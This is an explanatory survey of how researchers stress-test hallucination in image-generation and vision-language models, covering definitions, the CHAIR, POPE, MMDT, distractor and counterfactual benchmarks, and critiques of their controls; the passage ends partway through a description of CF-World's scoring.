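# Stress-test scenarios for hallucination in text-to-image and image-to-text models

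## What hallucination means for image models, and what a stress test is

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion or OpenAI's DALL·E, generates an image from a written prompt. An image-to-text model, which many papers call a vision-language model, takes an image, usually with a question, and answers in text. Both kinds can hallucinate, which means that their output departs from the prompt or the image even though a person would find the input clear. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) gives the example of a prompt for a bowl of apples that produces an image with oranges in the bowl as well. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that was shown a photograph of a woman talking on a phone and wrote a caption saying she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench in the photograph.

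A stress test provokes such errors on purpose. Its designer takes an ordinary prompt or image question, called the base item, and changes it in a way that should make the model more likely to invent, drop or misread something. Each way of changing the input is a scenario, such as adding a false assumption to the question or requesting two objects that rarely appear together. The added risk of error usually comes from the model's prior, which is what its training data makes likely before it uses the prompt or image.

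### Which errors count

Papers disagree about which errors count as hallucination, and a model's score depends on the definition used. One of the broadest definitions comes from MMDT (Multimodal DecodingTrust), a benchmark that tests image models on six aspects of trustworthiness, including hallucination. *MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as any deviation from the expected response when the input is clear, straightforward, free of adversarial noise and interpretable by a human. These conditions exclude errors that a blurred photograph or deliberately engineered pixels would explain. Under this definition, omitting an object named in the prompt from the picture is a hallucination, and so is showing the wrong number or colour. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) goes further by including any conflict with established world knowledge.

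Narrower definitions limit "hallucination" to content the model made up. In image reconstruction, where software rebuilds a picture from incomplete measurements, *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses the word only for meaningful-looking content that the software introduced or amplified without support, and treats blur and missing texture as ordinary error. Medical imaging has no settled usage. According to *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025), some studies count only tissue the software added, while others also count tissue it removed.

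For generated images, Kasaei and Rohban define hallucination narrowly, as an object, attribute or relation between objects that the model adds without being asked. They call it "neglect" when the model leaves out a requested object, and "misalignment" when it gets a requested detail wrong. *RODS* (2025) describes a looser usage, in which hallucination means visual artefacts and impossible anatomy, whatever the prompt said.

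A single picture can show how much these accounts differ. One of MMDT's counting prompts is "Generate an image of three people, two baseball bats, and one sports ball." A model might draw three people and one ball but only one bat, add a baseball glove, and give one person six fingers.

| In the picture | MMDT: any departure from the expected output | The 2025 survey: conflict with input or world knowledge | Kasaei and Rohban: unrequested additions | *RODS*: artefacts and impossible content |
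|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bat instead of two | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A glove that nobody requested | Open | Open | Yes | No |
| Six fingers on a hand | Open | Yes | Open | Yes |

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) argue that every definition of hallucination presupposes three things: a reference world that fixes what is true for the task, a view of that world that the model gets, and a policy for which source to trust when sources conflict. An output hallucinates when at least one claim in it is false given these three things. They write about language models, but the scheme carries over to images fairly easily. If the prompt is the reference world, one bat contradicts it. The prompt doesn't mention gloves, and Liu and colleagues mark such claims "unknown" and do not automatically treat them as hallucinations. Kasaei and Rohban in effect read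 the prompt as a complete list of what the image should contain, which makes the glove an error.

Unrequested additions like the glove matter because they can expose a bias, such as when a model always draws "a doctor" as a man or a wedding cake as white and tiered. Most automatic checks of generated images test only whether the requested things are there, so they miss additions. MMDT's own counting score misses them too. It is the share of named objects that appear in the right number, so the baseball picture would score two thirds, and neither the glove nor the sixth finger would affect the result.

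But the narrow definition is hard to apply to a single image. Taken literally, it counts any attribute the prompt does not imply as a hallucination. Nearly every image would fail, because an image of a shirt has to show some colour even if the prompt implies none. The examples given with the definition mostly describe what a model does *consistently*, which suggests that hallucination is a property of many images from the same prompt rather than of any one image.

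Researchers working on image-to-text models settled the same dispute early, by focusing on invented content. Rohrbach and colleagues set missing objects aside because nobody expects a caption to list everything in the scene. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names missing objects as one of two typical failures, but reports that the field mostly ignores them because human judges mind a false statement more than an incomplete one. That reasoning does not apply to generated images. A prompt specifies what the picture must contain, so leaving out a bat that the prompt asked for is a failure, while some additions (grass, sky, a shirt of some colour) are unavoidable. The broad definition, which counts both omissions and inventions, therefore seems more useful for stress tests, provided that readers remember a score may mix the two.

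Invention has also come to cover more than objects. Bai and colleagues sort it into wrong categories, wrong attributes (including counts) and wrong relations. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise lists errors of number, position, size and state. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) adds misread text and also answers that are more specific than the image supports. Its annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination when the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, even if the beach happens to be Thai. They accept "a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Liu and colleagues would class an unsupported guess about the beach as "unknown", so the same answer could lower a model's score on one benchmark but not on another.

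### From object counts to scenarios

The first tests measured how often a model invents an object and little else. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which has two forms:

- CHAIR per instance = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per sentence = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

The test used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects and written several captions for each picture. It covered only 80 COCO object types, mapped synonyms onto them ("player" to "person"), and counted an object as present if either the outlines or the human captions included it. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the 2018 models contained an invented object.

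A rate like that doesn't show whether the model misread the picture or completed a familiar phrase. To find out, Rohrbach and colleagues compared each error with the predictions of two auxiliary models, an image model that saw only the picture and a language model that saw only the preceding words. In one example, the caption for a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork, which the language model predicted and the image model did not. Captioning models that hallucinated more tended to make this linguistic kind of error. The tests were clever, but they could only diagnose errors that had already happened to turn up.

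CHAIR scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then "a brief description" of the same images, and the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Longer answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. Their replacement, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. It exposed a different weakness, a tendency to answer "yes". On the easiest version, LLaVA did so about 95% of the time and got 54% of the questions right, compared with the 50% it would get by always answering "yes".

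POPE chooses its absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with what the image shows. This is close to a stress-test scenario. If a model handles random absent objects well but fails on objects that usually appear with a dining table, the difference points to learned associations, which a single error rate could not reveal. Both tests are still in use. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) reports POPE.

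HallusionBench (2024) focuses on the causes of hallucination. According to Liu and colleagues, it treats hallucination as a conflict between what a model has learned from language and what the image shows. It separates failures in which a strong prior overrides the visual evidence from those in which the visual system misinterprets a difficult picture. Later designers also built the conflict into their test items, so they didn't have to rely on it occurring by chance.

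### Six scenarios and five tasks

MMDT is the fullest example of this approach because it applies the same scenarios to both text-to-image and image-to-text models. Its hallucination section is a grid of six scenarios by five tasks. The scenarios are natural selection, distraction, counterfactual reasoning, co-occurrence, misleading and OCR (optical character recognition, which here also covers drawing text). The tasks are what the model has to get right, which can be objects, counts, attributes, spatial relations or actions.

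The grid is incomplete. Xu and colleagues leave out actions for generated images because they saw no reliable way to judge whether a still picture shows the right action. They also leave actions out of counterfactual image questions. The OCR scenario uses four kinds of text trap instead of the five tasks.

For each task, Xu and colleagues built 2,000 candidate items from COCO for text-to-image models and 2,000 for image-to-text models. They used a language model, Llama 3, to turn the human captions into prompts ("Generate an image of a rusty fire hydrant") or into questions with answers. Counting items come directly from COCO's object labels, and each has three types of object with a known number of each type. For spatial items, the correct answer is always left, right, above or below, and they took it from the objects' coordinates in the photograph.

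The baseball prompt shows what each scenario does. Its natural-selection, distraction and counterfactual versions follow MMDT's procedure. The other three are illustrations, because MMDT builds those scenarios from separate material. The image questions on the right all follow MMDT.

| Scenario | The baseball prompt | An image question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Unchanged: three people, two bats, one ball | Unchanged: how many chairs, dining tables and refrigerators are there? |
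| Distraction | The name of an object follows a programmer's comment mark such as # or % | Red boxes surround some of the objects, or irrelevant ones |
| Counterfactual reasoning | "But now" remove three people, add one bat and remove the ball; the correct picture has three bats, no people and no ball | How many of each would there be with two chairs fewer, one more table and one refrigerator fewer? |
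| Co-occurrence | Players and bats, with an explicit request for no ball | The photograph shows a tennis racket, and editing software has erased the ball |
| Misleading | A passage about a full baseball team precedes the same request | The question mentions an object that the photograph lacks |
| OCR | One player's shirt must carry the word "swimming" | The word "rainy" lies across a picture of a sunny day |

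The "natural selection" scenario consists of ordinary items that happen to be difficult. Xu and colleagues found them by running three surrogate models, which they used only to select candidates that were hard enough to keep. They narrowed down the other scenarios in a similar way.

### What the subtraction measures

The measurement behind a scenario is a difference:

effect = accuracy on the base items − accuracy on the same items after the change

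Xu and colleagues report the surrogate models' accuracy on the full pools, before any selection. Stable Diffusion 2 averaged 42.9% on the base prompts, 41.4% with comment marks and 25.8% with counterfactual conditions. Comment marks therefore lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and counterfactual conditions lowered it by 17.1. Nearly all of the errors with comment marks were there without them, but someone who saw only the 41.4% might well have concluded that comment marks cause severe hallucination.

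Averages over tasks can also mislead. Under counterfactual conditions, Stable Diffusion 2's score fell 51.1 points on attributes but rose 2.4 on counting, perhaps because some of the changed prompts specify zero of an object, which a model that tends to omit things gets right by accident. On spatial relations it started at 1.1%, so the score could fall by at most 1.1 points, and a small drop there isn't evidence of robustness.

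The subtraction works only if both accuracies come from the same items. In MMDT's headline table they don't, because each scenario has its own set of hard items. The natural-selection set consists of prompts that the surrogate models failed, while the distraction set favours prompts that they had handled well before the change. DALL·E 3 scores 33.4% on the first set and 54.3% on the second, so subtracting one from the other would wrongly suggest that comment marks improve the model by 21 points. Co-occurrence, misleading and OCR have no common base pool to subtract from, so MMDT's figures for them are accuracies on difficult items, not effects.

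Even a proper pair of items may differ in more than the trap. The counterfactual baseball prompt is longer than the original and requires arithmetic, and either difference could lower accuracy even if the model's prior had no effect. A control item, which is a prompt of similar length and difficulty without the trap, accounts for these differences. For the baseball prompt, the control might ask for three bats in an equally roundabout way, without first mentioning the people and the ball that must be absent from the image.

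## Adding distracting symbols, boxes and irrelevant context

A distractor is something a benchmark designer adds to a prompt, image or question without changing the correct answer. For example, a photograph of three cats still shows three cats after someone draws a red box on it. Distractors take little work to add because the designer can keep the existing answers. MMDT uses comment marks and red boxes. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 add objects, whole pictures or passages of text, and several of them have better controls than MMDT.

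### Comment marks in prompts

Programmers use symbols such as #, % and // to mark comments, which the computer skips when it runs the code. Xu and colleagues reasoned that image models have seen some code during training and might also skip a word that follows one of these symbols. They put a symbol directly before the word that the test is about and a line break after it. MMDT's baseball prompt might become:

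```
Generate an image of three people, two #baseball bats
and one sports ball.
```

In Python, "baseball bats" would now be a comment, and the program would continue on the next line. The image model should still draw three people, two bats and one ball.

The reasoning about code is plausible, but the test can't confirm it. Xu and colleagues name Markdown as one source of the marks, but # introduces a heading in Markdown, which makes the words after it more prominent. In ordinary English, % suggests a percentage. Any stray character in the middle of a sentence might also do the same damage. A control prompt with an arbitrary symbol, such as ~, in the same place would help settle this, but MMDT doesn't have one.

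### Red boxes on images

For image questions, Xu and colleagues drew red boxes using the object positions that come with the COCO photographs. The placement depends on the task:

- For questions about objects, attributes and actions, they put boxes on one to three objects at random.
- For counting, they made the number of boxes misleading. If a photograph shows three cats, they might box only two of them, or add boxes around unrelated objects.
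- For spatial questions, they boxed one of the two objects in the question and one unrelated object.

In their spatial example, the question is about a cat and a bathtub, but the boxes are on the cat and a cup. If the cat is above the bathtub and to the left of the cup, the correct answer is "above", but a model that follows the boxes would say "left".

### When a distractor is fair

Unlike a stray symbol, a red box has a common meaning, because people draw boxes on pictures to show what they are talking about. Someone who boxes two of three cats and asks how many cats there are may well mean those two. The answer "two" is literally wrong, but it is a sensible guess at what the user meant and doesn't show that the model overlooked a cat. The spatial example is less ambiguous because the question names the bathtub. Random boxes on recognition questions are mostly harmless, since "What is the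 cat doing?" has the same answer wherever the boxes are, at least if there is only one cat.

MMDT's definition of hallucination requires an input that is clear to a person. Xu and colleagues had people check every selected item and its label, but a checker who already knows the expected answer may not notice that a box suggests a different answer. Showing the boxed images to new people and seeing whether they agree on the answer would be more convincing. A simpler check is to add "Ignore the red boxes" to the question. If the errors disappear, the model was probably treating the boxes as pointers, which is not really hallucination.

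In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) set conditions for a fair distractor. It must have an obvious meaning, be true and visually plausible, and be irrelevant to the question, so that the correct answer stays the same. It may also suggest a plausible wrong answer. They used an image generator to add distractors to 800 image questions, many of them mathematical. Human experts then removed every item that broke a condition, which left 506. MMDT's counting boxes would probably fail this check, because a box around two of the cats seems relevant to the question.

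*On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (2025) presents I-ScienceQA, an earlier and less strict benchmark with 8,100 items and four kinds of added images and text. A language model wrote the added text, some of which contradicts the original material, while the rest is irrelevant. Both can throw a model off, but only the contradictory text tests whether it accepts a false statement.

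Irrelevant detail is harder to add fairly to an image prompt than to a question. A question can still have one clear answer after a long story, but nearly every noun in an image prompt names something to draw. If the baseball prompt mentioned that the photographer had eggs for breakfast, a picture with eggs in it would be odd, though the user did mention them. This may be why MMDT's prompts contain only symbols, although Xu and colleagues describe the scenario as covering irrelevant context too. It may also be why most later work on distractors has dealt with questions about images.

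### MMDT's scores and the floor under spatial reasoning

Xu and colleagues tested eight text-to-image models and ten image-to-text models, each on 500 items they had selected for difficulty. The models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the pattern across tasks.

| Task | Text-to-image, with comment marks | Image-to-text, with red boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 57.3–77.8% | 51.0–81.0% |
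| Counts | 17.2–49.9% | 48.0–77.0% |
| Attributes | 68.8–95.2% | 39.0–69.0% |
| Spatial relations | 0.3–6.4% | 30.0–74.0% |
| Actions | Not tested | 40.0–65.0% |
| Average over tasks | 37.8–54.3% | 48.6–70.0% |

For generated images, accuracy varies much more between tasks than between models. DALL·E 3 got 95.2% of the attributes right but only 1.6% of the spatial relations. Xu and colleagues conclude that comment marks "significantly impair spatial reasoning tasks" but do less harm to objects and attributes.

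Their own results don't support this. On the full pool of spatial prompts, the three surrogate models scored as follows:

| Surrogate model | Spatial accuracy without marks | Spatial accuracy with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| OpenDalle | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Kandinsky | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Two of the three models improved slightly with the marks, but their scores had almost no room to fall, a floor effect also seen with the counterfactual prompts. On counting and attributes, where the surrogates had room to get worse, their accuracy fell by about two points on average. If anything, this suggests that the marks reduce accuracy.

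The spatial scores are low because the task is very hard. One prompt asks for a ball above a cup, the cup to the right of a baseball glove, and the glove to the left of the ball. Xu and colleagues selected 125 prompts, favouring those that the surrogates had handled well without the marks, but at 1% accuracy only about 20 of 2,000 prompts would produce a fully correct picture. Most of the selected spatial prompts were therefore probably failing even without the marks. A fair test of their claim would use easier prompts, perhaps with only two objects, that models get right at least half the time without any marks.

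The image-to-text scores have no such floor, but their ranking is surprising. LLaVA, a fairly weak open model, averaged 59.5% with the red boxes, ahead of GPT-4o at 57.8% and Gemini Pro 1.5 at 48.6%. The selection of questions may have favored LLaVA, because they were meant to be questions the surrogates could answer without the boxes, and one surrogate was another version of LLaVA. Alternatively, the stronger models may have learned to treat a box as a pointer. Xu and colleagues do not report how the ten models did on the same images without boxes, so their results can't separate these explanations.

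### Adding whole pictures

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from one picture, drawn from five existing benchmarks, and added up to five irrelevant pictures to each. The question, the correct answer and the relevant picture stayed the same. For most of the benchmarks, they also rejected any extra picture that was enough to answer the question by itself.

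Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one extra picture and by 13.3 points with five. To test whether the longer input alone explained the drop, Huynh and colleagues replaced the extra pictures with black rectangles of the same size. Accuracy then fell by only 0.9 points with one rectangle and 3.2 points with five. So with five pictures, about three quarters of the loss came from what the pictures showed and the rest from the length of the input.

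A second control checks whether models fail only because they use the wrong picture, since a user who sends six pictures and asks "Where is the wineglass?" hasn't said which one to use. Some models did have trouble choosing the right picture. With five extra pictures, LLaVA-OneVision picked out the relevant one only 26% to 34% of the time. But Qwen2.5-VL found it at least 81% of the time on every benchmark, and its accuracy still fell by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant picture in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points. Accuracy returned to normal only when Huynh and colleagues removed the other pictures after the model had chosen correctly.

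The clearest case of distraction comes from questions about the sizes of computer-generated shapes. Qwen2.5-VL identified the relevant picture 99.4% of the time, but its score on the questions fell from 70.7% to 36.4% when five other pictures were included. The scoring is strict, since a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every rotated order of the answer options. Even so, a model that can identify the relevant picture and still answers wrongly has clearly been distracted, which an error on a boxed photograph can't show.

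Huynh and colleagues also looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL. In its middle layers, the parts of the model that represent the question draw information from all the pictures, including the irrelevant ones. Blocking this flow from the irrelevant pictures corrected 47% of the errors they had caused and spoiled only 5% of the previously correct answers. Blocking the exchange of information between pictures instead corrected 10% and spoiled 57%. This suggests that irrelevant content reduces accuracy mainly by getting mixed into the model's representation of the question.

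### Adding objects to a picture

Extra pictures are easy to control but not very realistic. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) instead added objects to the picture itself. They started with 4,050 photographs of a single animal, vehicle or musical instrument and used Google's Gemini image editor to insert one to four other objects. The model had to classify the original object.

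The added objects were of three kinds, depending on what they usually appear with. A birdcage is "aligned" in a photograph of a bird and "conflicting" in a photograph of a vehicle, while a television is "irrelevant" in either. People checked the edited pictures and rejected any in which the original object had changed or the editor had added something from another of the classes. The second check keeps the test fair, because a picture with both a dog and a bird might have two defensible answers.

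Conflicting objects lowered accuracy most, and aligned ones did little or no harm, as one would expect if the models rely on learned associations between objects and their surroundings. The editing itself is unlikely to have caused the loss, because the aligned pictures were edited in the same way and accuracy hardly fell. Without that comparison, editing could have been the cause, since every edited picture had been through an image generator and was 1,024 pixels wide, while the original photographs were 224.

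The pattern was different in a second set of items, where Bae and colleagues placed unrelated figures next to geometry problems. Tables, which served as the irrelevant material, did more harm than figures from the same or a different area of geometry. The researchers suggest that this was because tables were the most unfamiliar thing to find beside a geometry problem. The strength of a distractor therefore depends on the task, and a benchmark with only one kind may underestimate the harm.

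### Adding text to a question

The simplest text distractor is an unrelated passage. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) describes a test that adds random Wikipedia passages after image questions and compares the answers with those given without the passages. The passages generally lowered accuracy and made negative answers more common. The effect was stronger when an added sentence presented the passage as possibly related to the image. This version is less fair, since a model told that a passage may be relevant has some reason to use it.

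A caption for the wrong image is a more realistic distractor, because software often sends a model images together with captions or retrieved text. *MoGround* (2026) took questions that models could answer correctly from the image alone and tested what predicted whether an irrelevant caption would change the answer. The best predictor was the model's confidence before it saw the caption, measured as the gap between the scores of its two highest-rated answers. When a question whose answer changed was paired with one whose answer didn't, the first had the smaller gap 87% of the time on one set of items and 92% on another, compared with 50% by chance.

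Irrelevant captions therefore seem mostly to change answers that were already uncertain. The same model and distractors will show a large effect on a benchmark full of borderline questions and almost none on one full of easy questions. Benchmark designers could report the effect separately for questions that the model answered confidently and questions that it barely got right.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

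One might expect a model that writes out its reasoning before answering to notice that a distractor is irrelevant. Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary models with versions that developers had trained to reason at length. Their 506 questions gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy without distractor | Accuracy with distractor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
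| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Its reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

The drops are calculated from unrounded scores. All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the models they were based on, and five of the six also scored lower than those models once the distractors were added. The gap isn't always large. For Qwen3-VL, it is 2.8 points, or about 14 of the 506 questions. Sun and colleagues ruled out the possibility that reasoning models are just worse at coping with altered pictures. When they applied blur, noise and similar damage to the same 506 images, the reasoning models kept slightly more of their accuracy than the ordinary ones.

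These comparisons are between separately trained models, so other differences in training could be responsible. GPT-5's written reasoning gives some further evidence, since it mentioned the distractor in 9.1% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones. A mention doesn't prove that the distractor caused the error, because a model that is already stuck on a problem may start to describe whatever else is in the picture.

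Bae and colleagues came closer to showing cause. They looked at which visual details four reasoning models mentioned and whether each belonged to the original object or to an added one. For Qwen3-VL with conflicting objects, accuracy was near zero when more than half of the details belonged to the added objects, and above 97% when less than a fifth did. Accuracy then rose when they prevented the final answer from drawing on the words about the added objects, and fell when they did the same with the words about the original object. This suggests that the added objects affect the answer through the written reasoning.

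Bae and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length to compare long and short reasoning on the same problem. Adding objects to the picture lowered accuracy at every length but did not make the reasoning longer. Adding irrelevant sentences to the question did make it longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the extra length. Limiting how much a model writes might therefore help with irrelevant text, but probably not with clutter in the picture.

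Instructing the model to identify the main object and reason only from its features helped only a little. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.2 points on the edited photographs and by 1.8 to 4.0 points on a dataset of birds in front of misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. Huynh and colleagues achieved a larger gain by training Qwen2.5-VL to give the same answers with and without the irrelevant pictures. Its strict score with five irrelevant pictures rose by an average of 16 points, with no loss on single pictures.

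## Asking for counterfactual changes

Unlike a distractor, a counterfactual instruction changes the correct answer. The prompt or question describes a scene and adds a hypothetical change, and the model has to draw or describe the result. If a photograph shows two chairs and the question asks how many there would be with two fewer, the correct answer is zero. Designers use such items to test whether a model applies the change or falls back on the original scene or on what is usual. But the items also require reasoning, so a wrong answer has more possible causes than in a test with distractors.

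### How MMDT changes the answer

Xu and colleagues turned MMDT's base items into counterfactual ones task by task. For counting, they added or removed random numbers of objects. They used Llama 3 to write many of the other changes.

| Task | Image prompt with its change | Correct picture | Image question with its change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A giraffe and a zebra; remove both and add a panda | A panda, no giraffe, no zebra | A surfboard leans on a wheelbarrow; a garden bench replaces the wheelbarrow | Garden bench |
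| Counts | Three people, two bats, one ball; remove the people and the ball, add a bat | Three bats, no people, no ball | Two chairs, one table, one refrigerator; remove the chairs and the refrigerator, add a table | Zero, two, zero |
| Attributes | A rusty fire hydrant, had it never been exposed to weather or wear | An immaculate hydrant | A TV and some sinks swap materials | Whatever the sinks are made of |
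| Spatial relations | A ball is above a cup, and both are to the right of a glove; the ball and the glove swap places | The glove is above the cup, and both are to the right of the ball | A spoon is to the left of a bowl; the bowl and a cup swap places | Above |

The counts are hard to dispute, but some of the other answers are debatable. A hydrant that has never been exposed to weather might be dusty from years in a warehouse, or it might be unpainted. "Immaculate" is one reasonable answer among several, and a fairer item would accept any answer describing a hydrant without rust. A stranger example asks what a man's emotion would be if his snowboard suddenly slid downhill while he was posing. The accepted answers are "happy" and its synonyms, although most people would probably say "surprised". Xu and colleagues give this as an example of an *ordinary* attribute question. If the base pool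 contains many hypothetical questions like it, comparing base items with counterfactual ones will understate the effect of the change.

The wheelbarrow question has a different problem. It contains its own answer, so a model could reply "garden bench" without looking at the photograph. The image prompts oddly combine a request for a picture of one scene with a question about what it would look like if something were different, so a user might reasonably expect a before-and-after pair. An object detector that counts everything in the picture would mark that pair wrong.

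### MMDT's scores in early 2025

Xu and colleagues again tested the models on 500 hard items each for text-to-image and image-to-text. DALL·E 3 averaged 33.5%, and the other seven text-to-image models scored between 13.3% and 20.3%. Among image-to-text models, GPT-4o scored highest at 50.7% and LLaVA lowest at 19.9%.

| Task | Text-to-image | Image-to-text |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 34.1–58.9% | 21.6–66.4% |
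| Counts | 12.2–42.4% | 26.7–78.7% |
| Attributes | 1.6–32.8% | 6.4–31.2% |
| Spatial relations | 0.0–1.6% | 13.6–32.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that closed models handle counterfactuals better than open ones, but their results are mixed. Among image generators, the closed model DALL·E 3 did better than the open models, while two other closed models, DALL·E 2 (18.1%) and Amazon's Nova Canvas (14.4%), scored below the open models Flux and DeepFloyd IF. On questions about images, the open model Llama 3.2 scored 47.3%, compared with 45.9% for GPT-4V and 28.1% for Gemini Pro 1.5, both closed.

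The full pools again show the effect of the change itself. Averaged over the four tasks that have both versions, the three surrogate models for image questions lost 11, 15 and 5 points. The drop was most consistent on attributes, at 15 or 16 points for each surrogate. For generated images, Kandinsky lost 16 points on average and 43 on attributes, and OpenDalle lost 23 and 61. These drops are about as large as those for Stable Diffusion 2.

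The hydrant prompt suggests a simple reason for the drop on attributes. The word "rusty" is still in the prompt after the change, while "immaculate" never appears, so a model that draws whatever the prompt mentions will produce rust. A learned prior doesn't really explain this error. Most hydrants in photographs are presumably painted and rust-free, so the prior should, if anything, help the model. Many MMDT items test whether a model correctly applies a later sentence that cancels an earlier one, which is useful to know but has little to do with what the model learned about objects such as hydrants.

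### Three abilities in one score

To get a counterfactual item right, a model has to do three things, and the baseball prompt shows how each can fail:

- **Understand the instruction.** The model has to treat "but now" as a correction to the first sentence. One that doesn't will draw people, bats and a ball.
- **Infer the outcome.** It has to work out that two bats plus one makes three, and that nobody is left in the scene.
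- **Render the outcome.** It has to draw exactly three bats and no people. For an image question, the matching ability is perception, since a model that sees three chairs where there are two will subtract correctly and still be wrong.

Simple controls can separate these abilities. A prompt for "three baseball bats and nothing else" tests rendering alone. If the model can write, asking it to list what the picture should contain tests the other two abilities without any drawing. For image questions, the designer can ask the original question to test perception, then state the original counts in words and ask for the result of the change. MMDT reports none of these checks for the models it ranks.

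An older benchmark, C-VQA, reports the original question beside the changed one. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *What If the TV Was Off?*, added hypothetical conditions to 3,144 questions about ordinary photographs. ChatGPT wrote most of the conditions without seeing the images. At least two people then checked each item, corrected wrong answers and removed questions that had no definite answer. The models tested are now outdated, but the question pairs are still instructive.

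| Type of question | Example | LLaVA-1.5-13B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count | How many would there be if two were removed? | 62.0% → 41.0% | 50.4% → 14.6% |
| Indirect count | How many cats would there be if the TV was off? | 66.4% → 41.2% | 56.8% → 40.7% |
| Yes or no | Would the cat be asleep if it was woken up? | 88.0% → 60.7% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

The TV question is clever because some of the cats are on the screen. A model has to work out which cats would disappear, rather than just count them all.

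The pairs allow a rough estimate of how much of the failure comes from perception. LLaVA got 62.0% of the original direct counts right and 41.0% of the changed ones. If it could answer a changed question correctly only when it had counted correctly to begin with, it applied the change properly about two thirds of the time (41.0 ÷ 62.0). On that assumption, 38 points of its 59-point error rate came from errors in the original count.

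GPT-4V's results are harder to explain. It lost 36 points on direct counts but only 16 on the more difficult indirect ones. Weak arithmetic is an unlikely cause because the sums involve adding or removing a few objects. Its answers may have rejected the premise or been phrased in a way that the scoring didn't recognize. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on only a tenth of the questions because access was limited.

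The question about the sleeping cat has the same flaw as the one about the garden bench, since anyone can tell without the photograph that a cat is awake after someone wakes it. C-VQA also has 3,000 questions about computer-generated flowers and dots, but the three models with reported results scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing even before the counterfactual change, so these questions don't measure how well the models handle counterfactuals.

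Newer question sets have moved from arithmetic towards cause and effect. *DeFacto* (2025) describes CFMM, a manually labelled set from 2024 that adds hypothetical conditions to image questions. *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision* (2025) introduces CounterVQA, which has more than 3,000 questions about more than 700 videos. At its easiest level, the model must predict how changing one action would affect the next. Because the model has to decide whether the first action caused the second or only came before it, the test demands more reasoning but measures hallucination less directly.

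### CF-World's matched prompts

CF-World (Counterfactual-World) is the best-controlled test so far for generated images. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* to test whether image models apply an altered law of nature or only reproduce what usually happens. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects food whenever the farmer comes and is wrong at Thanksgiving.

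Each scenario has three prompts about the same scene. One of them concerns a person wading in a swimming pool:

| Level | What the prompt contains | The pool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The scene under ordinary laws | A person wades in the water |
| Explicit | The altered law and its visible outcome | Surface tension is infinitely strong, so the person walks on top of the water |
| Implicit | The altered law alone | Surface tension is infinitely strong |

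The explicit and implicit prompts should produce the same picture. They differ only in whether the model has to infer the outcome. The drop in performance from the explicit to the implicit level is therefore a fairly clean measure of inference, which MMDT cannot isolate.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios from laws taught in middle school, covering physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Five of the paper's co-authors reviewed the scenarios and kept the 1,092 that at least two of them approved, which gave 3,276 prompts. They rejected the others mainly because the correct picture was ambiguous or the deduction didn't work, which suggests that a language model's counterfactuals need a lot of checking.

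Even the pool example, which passed this review, is debatable. The implicit prompt asks for a person "wading", which means their legs are in the water. Surface tension also pulls water into drops, so infinite surface tension might not leave a flat pool to walk on. An image of an ordinary wader probably doesn't reflect the altered law, but it does match the word "wading" in the prompt.

### How CF-World scores a picture

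Gemini 3 Pro writes questions about each picture, and a vision-language model answers each with a score from 0 to 1. The questions cover three aspects, with fixed ranges of weights:

- **Visual integrity** (weight 1–3): is the picture technically sound?
- **Assessment point** (weight 12–16): does the main subject show the required outcome?
- **Logic consistency** (weight 7–9): does the rest of the scene follow the same law?

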